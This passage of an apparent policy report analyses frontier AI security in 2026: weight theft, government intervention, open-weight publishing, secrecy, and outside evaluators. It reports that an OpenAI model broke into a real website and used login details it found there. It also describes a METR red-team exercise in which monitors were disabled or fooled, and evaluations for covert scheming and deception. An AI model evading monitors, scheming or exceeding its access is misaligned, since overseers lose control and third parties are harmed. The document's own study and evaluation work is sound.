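| One merged national project | Fewer sites to guard and fewer people with access | Deciding what the country's best researchers build and who uses it |
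| Public ownership | Little more than a merged project, except freedom from pressure to sell | Owning the weights and chips, and employing the staff |

Sharing warnings is the cheapest of these measures. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to share reports of attacks and near misses through a centre, as banks and energy companies already do. Companies would probably need legal protection first, because a report could expose them to lawsuits, and cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law.

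Security standards that bind all American companies address the commercial pressure that Aschenbrenner described in *Situational Awareness*. When every company has to meet them, none loses customers to an American rival by slowing down for security, though it could still lose them to a foreign one.

Contracts could give companies access to sites that already guard nuclear secrets, such as the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Gekker and colleagues cite a RAND analysis of earlier partnerships, whose contracts often ran for more than 20 years. But a contract protects only the work it covers, so a thief can still take any copy of the same model that the company keeps on its ordinary servers.

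A supervised private company could have clearances, counterintelligence support and secure buildings, as defence contractors do. Merging or nationalizing companies would therefore add more to the government's power than to security. Aschenbrenner disagrees, citing an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only "more or less, a government project" could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This is one person's estimate, and the phrase might include a closely supervised company.

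Governments also have a mixed record of protecting their own facilities and data. Smirnov stole uranium from a state plant, and activists broke into Y-12, a US government site. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review of the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the review. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and work with officials to choose those partners.

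The order's section on reviews does not authorize compulsory licensing, but officials can still use other laws to block a model. The Commerce Department did so about ten days later, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, days after unveiling them. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol.

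OpenAI cooperated but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving customers one by one (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) was describing a shift of power from the companies to the government.

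The June restrictions strongly suggest that American officials can stop the sale of a model within days without owning the company or passing a new law. They are weak evidence of a plan to nationalize anything, because they applied to customers rather than research and were temporary. The public can now buy Fable 5.2. The restrictions also did little to prevent theft. Fewer customers may have slowed distillation, but the weights were no harder to copy from Anthropic's servers than before.

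Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it to more than ten companies at a closed meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and that the White House had not put any single official in charge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies couldn't really refuse once the White House considered a model a security risk. The action against Anthropic supports this view, because any company thinking of refusing had just seen a competitor take two models offline.

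Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its review criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic. The framework for testing AI models was still secret in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews cover how well a company protects its model weights or only what its models can do.

Officials also tried to control which governments saw new models. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House reportedly wanted American computer systems to be secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared the models with partners. If the report is right, the government was willing to delay even an ally's access, but it wanted to protect computers the models might attack rather than the models themselves.

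Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Audits could reveal poor security, but companies wouldn't have to fix it because the accord is voluntary.

On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as joint head, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President Vance and the treasury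 secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge might make it easier to pass classified warnings to companies, but the task force will consult companies, not run them as a national project would.

### Whether strong security leads to nationalization

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would eventually find the security situation unbearable and demand a crackdown, though perhaps not until superintelligence was imminent. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still private, but his deadline has not passed.

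Strong security could make a nationalized AI project easier to start. A company at SL5 would probably depend on officials to vet staff and warn of threats, and might work in government buildings. If the government took over, the same staff could continue their work without interruption. The government might not need to take over, because it could make the company comply by threatening to withdraw clearances.

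Weak security could also lead to nationalization if a theft created an emergency like the one in AI 2027. Officials would have less reason to step in if a company had already protected its models. Aschenbrenner argues that tightening security gradually would slow research less than a sudden crackdown. If companies could switch to SL5 within six months, as the SL5 Task Force intends, officials would have an alternative to a takeover.

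Suppose that weak security means a 50 per cent chance of a major theft, and that the government takes over in 40 per cent of cases after a theft but only 5 per cent otherwise. The overall chance of a takeover is 22.5 per cent. Now suppose that strong security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent but also makes a takeover easier, raising the chance of one without a theft from 5 to 15 per cent. The overall chance falls to 17.5 per cent. On these invented figures, strong security would make nationalization more likely only if it more than quadrupled the chance of a takeover without a theft.

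In 2026, the government intervened because of what the models could do, although no one had publicly reported stolen weights. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and described Mythos as a cyber weapon. A company with perfect security could have received the same attention. Securing models early may therefore remove one reason for a takeover, but it won't stop the government from intervening over very capable models.

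### One project or several

A single national project would have fewer sites and staff to protect than several competing companies, and could hold them all to one strict standard. This is partly why Dean expected China to reach SL5 before the US.

But a thief who broke into a merged project might get much more. Suppose three companies have similar models and each faces a 20 per cent chance of theft. The chance that a thief succeeds with at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If merging halves the chance that each attempt succeeds, but the thief makes all three attempts on the merged project, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. But if pooling the companies' researchers and chips also makes the model twice as valuable to the thief, the expected loss is slightly higher than before.

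A state project to build superintelligence faces dangers besides theft. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would give rivals reason to spy on it, sabotage it or attack it before it succeeded. Their argument starts from an assumption common among supporters of such a project, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If AI instead spreads gradually through many countries' economies, a rival has less reason to attack.

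On the same assumption, a private company close to superintelligence would also be a target, so public ownership doesn't create the danger. But an openly military project would be harder to present as ordinary business. In 2024 a US congressional commission publicly recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which would make a later American project difficult to disguise.

The government's performance in 2026 also raises doubts about whether it could run a merged project well. NBC Palm Springs reported that technology executives complained of conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department, and Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A national project would need one clear chain of command, but that would concentrate power.

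### Who controls a well-guarded project

Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain enough domestic power to escape democratic checks, and that developing it quickly and in secret would leave the public no say. A president, or an executive whose company kept its best model internal, could use such a system against political opponents.

Strong security adds to this danger because it leaves fewer potential whistleblowers as well as fewer potential spies. In Dean's forecast, the number of people with access to the leading company's most important secrets falls from about 2,000 to 100. If each person who knows about an abuse has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 100 per cent among 2,000 people, 63 per cent among 100, and 10 per cent among ten.

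A supervised private project has some protection against abuse by either the government or the company. Executives can challenge an improper government order in court, and inspectors can report an executive who misuses the model. Neither check works if the government and the company collude. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly through a joint board of government and industry, to stop either side from dominating. Because such a board would leave out everyone else, it would also need members who answer to neither side, such as judges or legislators from more than one party, with the clearances to see what the project is doing.

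Engineers could support these checks by extending the two-person rule from copying the weights to using them. A company and a separate public body might each hold a key, and both would have to agree before the model could be used for certain kinds of work, such as large military or surveillance tasks. This would slow an urgent response to an attack. The arrangement would also fail if one person could appoint and dismiss everyone who held a key.

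## Competition, open models and outside scrutiny

Strict security can concentrate power in a market as well as inside one well-guarded project. If the law requires developers to protect very capable models from spies, only companies that can afford the protection will be able to build such models.

### One security bill, two developers

Many security costs, such as those of a shielded building, an isolated network and a round-the-clock security team, barely depend on a company's size. Suppose this protection costs $200 million a year. That would be half the annual spending of a developer that spends $400 million, but only 0.5% for one that spends $40 billion, which is about the annual rate at which Anthropic was buying compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

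A smaller developer facing strict security rules might sell itself to a larger one, or stop before its models became capable enough to need the protection. Large companies would then have fewer rivals, so they have a commercial reason to support strict rules whatever they think about theft. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose ways for the US to prepare for AI that automates AI research, but they want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

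Lawmakers could prevent much of this by applying the duty only to models above a certain capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports compulsory safety testing with such a threshold, and welcomes proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. A similar exemption from security rules would spare most small companies, and security is a fairly small cost for the companies still covered. A final training run will soon cost about $1 billion, and final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company building such a model therefore probably spends around $10 billion on research compute, and spending $200 million on security would add about 2 per cent to that.

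A threshold fixed at one capability exempts fewer small developers each year, because that capability gets cheaper to reach. If methods improve threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years, and protecting it for a year would cost five times as much as training it. Lawmakers could end the duty once anyone can download an equally capable model, since stealing the protected one would then add little danger. But some abilities may be so dangerous that nobody should ever publish a model that has them. The duty would have to stay for those models, and small developers would have to pay for it or avoid building them.

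Thresholds based on a company's size have a different weakness. California's transparency law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares startups, but it could also leave out a well-funded company that has a dangerous model but no products on sale.

Small developers could also share the cost. If ten of them rented space in one secure data centre, each would pay $20 million, or 5 per cent of a $400 million budget. But the owner would probably be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sell their own AI services. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in security, which even the largest companies may need to reach SL5. Subsidising only the leading companies would widen their advantage, so a government could require any site it pays for to admit smaller developers at the same price.

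Nobody has measured how much a strict security duty would reduce competition, because neither the EU's code nor California's law requires a particular security level. There is a little evidence about the effects of restricting who can use a model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks such restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Large customers can also benefit, as Apple, Google and Microsoft did from early access to Mythos Preview.

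The objection that security rules entrench established companies is strong when a rule covers every developer, but fairly weak when it covers only frontier models, because most companies already can't afford the compute to build them.

### A security rule is also a rule about publishing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copy is pointless because anyone can download another. A law that requires strong security for models above some capability therefore bans publishing them, whether or not lawmakers intended that. If lawmakers exempt open-weight models, the company in the earlier example can save $200 million a year by publishing, and anyone can then download the weights the law was meant to protect.

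American companies argued over the publication of model weights in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the government to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

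The signatories argue that universities and startups can build on a published model without training their own, and that many researchers can examine it, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also expect open models to increase competition between model developers and between suppliers of chips and cloud services. Finally, they are concerned about dependence on a few suppliers. A customer that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and can't be locked in to one provider.

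Two events in 2026 support the point about dependence. In June, a government order took two Anthropic models offline, which it could not have done to a model that customers had already downloaded. When Hugging Face tried in July to analyse the records of OpenAI's attack on it, commercial closed models refused on security grounds. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open models instead. Developers of closed models could fix this problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

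Commercial interests partly explain which companies signed. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains from every additional model. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open ones could undercut, but Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both signed. Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American companies from using them would shield American AI developers from competition without stopping criminals.

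### The most dangerous models

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and Anthropic agrees with much of the letter. He objects to releasing models that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or biological attack, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after publication. The signatories acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that broad access will help defenders more than attackers.

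Whether they are right probably depends on the kind of attack. In software, a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and help write the fix, as Mozilla did with Firefox. In biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that causes a pandemic. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

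Keeping models closed doesn't remove this danger, because thieves can still steal them. But protection near SL3 stops most criminals and small groups, even if it fails against a leading state. Publishing a model would help those criminals and small groups most, because a state that wants a biological weapon already has laboratories and scientists.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Amodei wants developers to test sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm works for most products because the maker can recall them after the first accident, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

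Suppose that publishing a model would be worth $2 billion to its users over six months, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that six more months of testing would reveal a danger serious enough to cancel the release. Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is greater than

$2 billion/0.05 = $40 billion.

A pandemic could easily do more damage than that. A model that slightly improves on existing hacking tools probably wouldn't, so the developer could publish it immediately. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a rule might treat the two dangers differently.

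A rule of this kind has to apply beyond one country, because if only American developers had to test or withhold their models, users could download a Chinese one. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because it also has reason to fear AI-designed pathogens. Until then, an American rule would keep American models from adding to the danger, but it could keep a dangerous ability rare only until Chinese developers caught up and published their own models.

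Developers may find ways to make open-weight models safer. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which could presumably let a developer confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and remove that part before release. If this works, a company could guard the complete model and publish the version without that part, and much of the conflict between security and openness would disappear.

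For now, the direct conflict between securing models and publishing them is limited mostly to companies that release models near the frontier. The best American models are closed for commercial reasons, so requiring their developers to guard them would not remove any existing open model. But it would stop a company that was behind from publishing a frontier model to win customers. Preventing such releases matters most for plans that rely on a lead, because if an American company published its best model, every rival could have it without stealing it.

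### What secrecy can hide

The measures that keep spies out of an AI company also keep out people who could check its safety work. An employee who can see only one team's results may not notice when another team's results contradict the company's public claims. Managers can call a test result confidential because it would help a thief or because it would embarrass them, and an outsider who can't see the result has trouble telling which reason applies.

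OpenAI had already faced this complaint in 2024. It fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and The Information reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers, and had told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he wrote about its security. If his account is accurate, secrecy rules helped OpenAI remove an employee who had complained that its security was too weak.

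Later that year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signatories were anonymous. Their request would be hard to reconcile with strict security, because each employee alone would decide when the other processes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

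### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that month. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently and which published its report in late August.

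OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

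The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
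- Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough for people to notice misbehaviour. He says that senior leaders knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

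All three deny leaking the information behind a press article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have given only their own side. Both accounts may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Only Korbak's account directly concerns METR, so the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to stop its staff from talking to evaluators in general.

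The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues warn that staff will avoid outside evaluators if conduct that seemed normal one month can end a career the next. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with these evaluators. Such rules would also help a security team, because employees who know what they may share outside the company are less likely to disclose too much by mistake.

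The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models and safety measures from inside the company.

### Testing inside the company

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the first agreements, which include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

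| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff but doesn't pay them |
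| Goodfire | How models work internally, to monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on how such an agreement protects secrets. Transluce's staff will see models' raw reasoning, records of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their report, and they are not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions.

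This arrangement lets outsiders see far more than a public report could contain, but under it the public knows least about the models it can't buy. Those may be the most capable ones, and a company with a strict security plan might keep its best model internal for a long time. People outside OpenAI would then have to rely on the board committee to act on any bad news.

Several researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to interview employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could protect secrets, but it would discourage anyone with a complaint.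 Apollo can publish what it learns in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. The work has just begun, so there are no results to judge yet.

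METR (2026) reports that in its earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher playing the part of a misbehaving AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could with a model that plans in writing. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did. Outsiders learned from the test how far to trust the monitoring, and there was no sign that the visit had exposed secrets.

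Each outsider given access to a model is another person who could steal it or help a thief. At the yearly risk of one in 1,000 per person used earlier, adding ten testers to 50 employees with access to the weights would raise the chance that at least one does so from 4.9 to 5.8 per cent. The real increase should be smaller, because most testers only need to use a model and don't need access to its weights.

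### Access without the file

Testers can often work remotely by sending a model questions. OpenAI gave outside groups secure access to early versions of GPT-5 so they could test skills such as hacking and deception. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers at CAISI used remote access to find two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that together allowed an attack to succeed about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

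In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about controlling AI agents. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no control over METR's conclusions. Four competitors accepted these terms, which suggests that confidentiality need not prevent outside testing. Readers cannot tell from the public version alone whether a company held back the worst evidence.

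Outside testers can work remotely even under tight limits on outgoing data. The answers to 10,000 short questions, at ten kilobytes each, would take 17 minutes to leave a weight enclave at 0.1 megabytes a second. Complete records of 10,000 long agent tasks, at a megabyte each, would take more than a day, so testers might read those on site. They would also need to work inside the company to study the weights or retrain the model.

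Outside testing also carries risks. In one exercise, a mistake in a third party's test environment connected OpenAI's models to the internet, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address. OpenAI reports that a model then broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. Testers also become targets, since a small non-profit may be easier to hack than the company whose secrets it holds. In February 2026 METR published a general account of how it protects confidential information. Companies could require evaluators to meet a specified security level, but the cost would favour the largest evaluators, just as security costs favour the largest developers.

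### Inspectors, ratings and protected reports

Government inspectors with security clearances could see material that a company would never show a non-profit. Fist and colleagues recommend placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies to follow their main research projects, internal AI use and risk management. They want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. This would go well beyond the tests CAISI has done so far. But inspectors who see the secrets can't tell the public what is wrong. At Y-12, officials inside a secret site accepted the contractor's favorable view of itself. Inspectors would be easier to trust if they reported to legislators from more than one party as well as to the administration.

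A company could also publish the security level it has reached, as judged by an outside reviewer, without describing its defences. A statement that it meets SL3 but not SL4 would let customers, investors and governments compare companies. A leading intelligence agency would learn little from the statement that it couldn't find out for itself, though criminals might learn which company was easiest to steal from. The company could reduce that risk by giving the regulator its rating immediately and the public a few months later, after fixing the worst weaknesses.

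Companies have tried only parts of this. Anthropic says which attackers its protections are not meant to stop, and Google DeepMind has published the security levels it recommends for different model abilities. The RAND ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic became public only through unnamed sources. A published rating from reviewers with access to the companies' systems would have been much harder to dispute.

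When inspections and ratings miss a problem, employees may be the only people who know about it. The law can give them somewhere safe to report it without letting each of them decide which secrets to publish. California's transparency law already bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues. It does not similarly protect staff who tell a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

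The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would protect more kinds of reports, including those about security weaknesses. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send it confidential risk assessments of the models they use internally. Fist and colleagues support both kinds of requirement. If these were in force, an employee who thought a company was hiding an incident could check whether it had filed a report and, if not, go to officials entitled to see the evidence.
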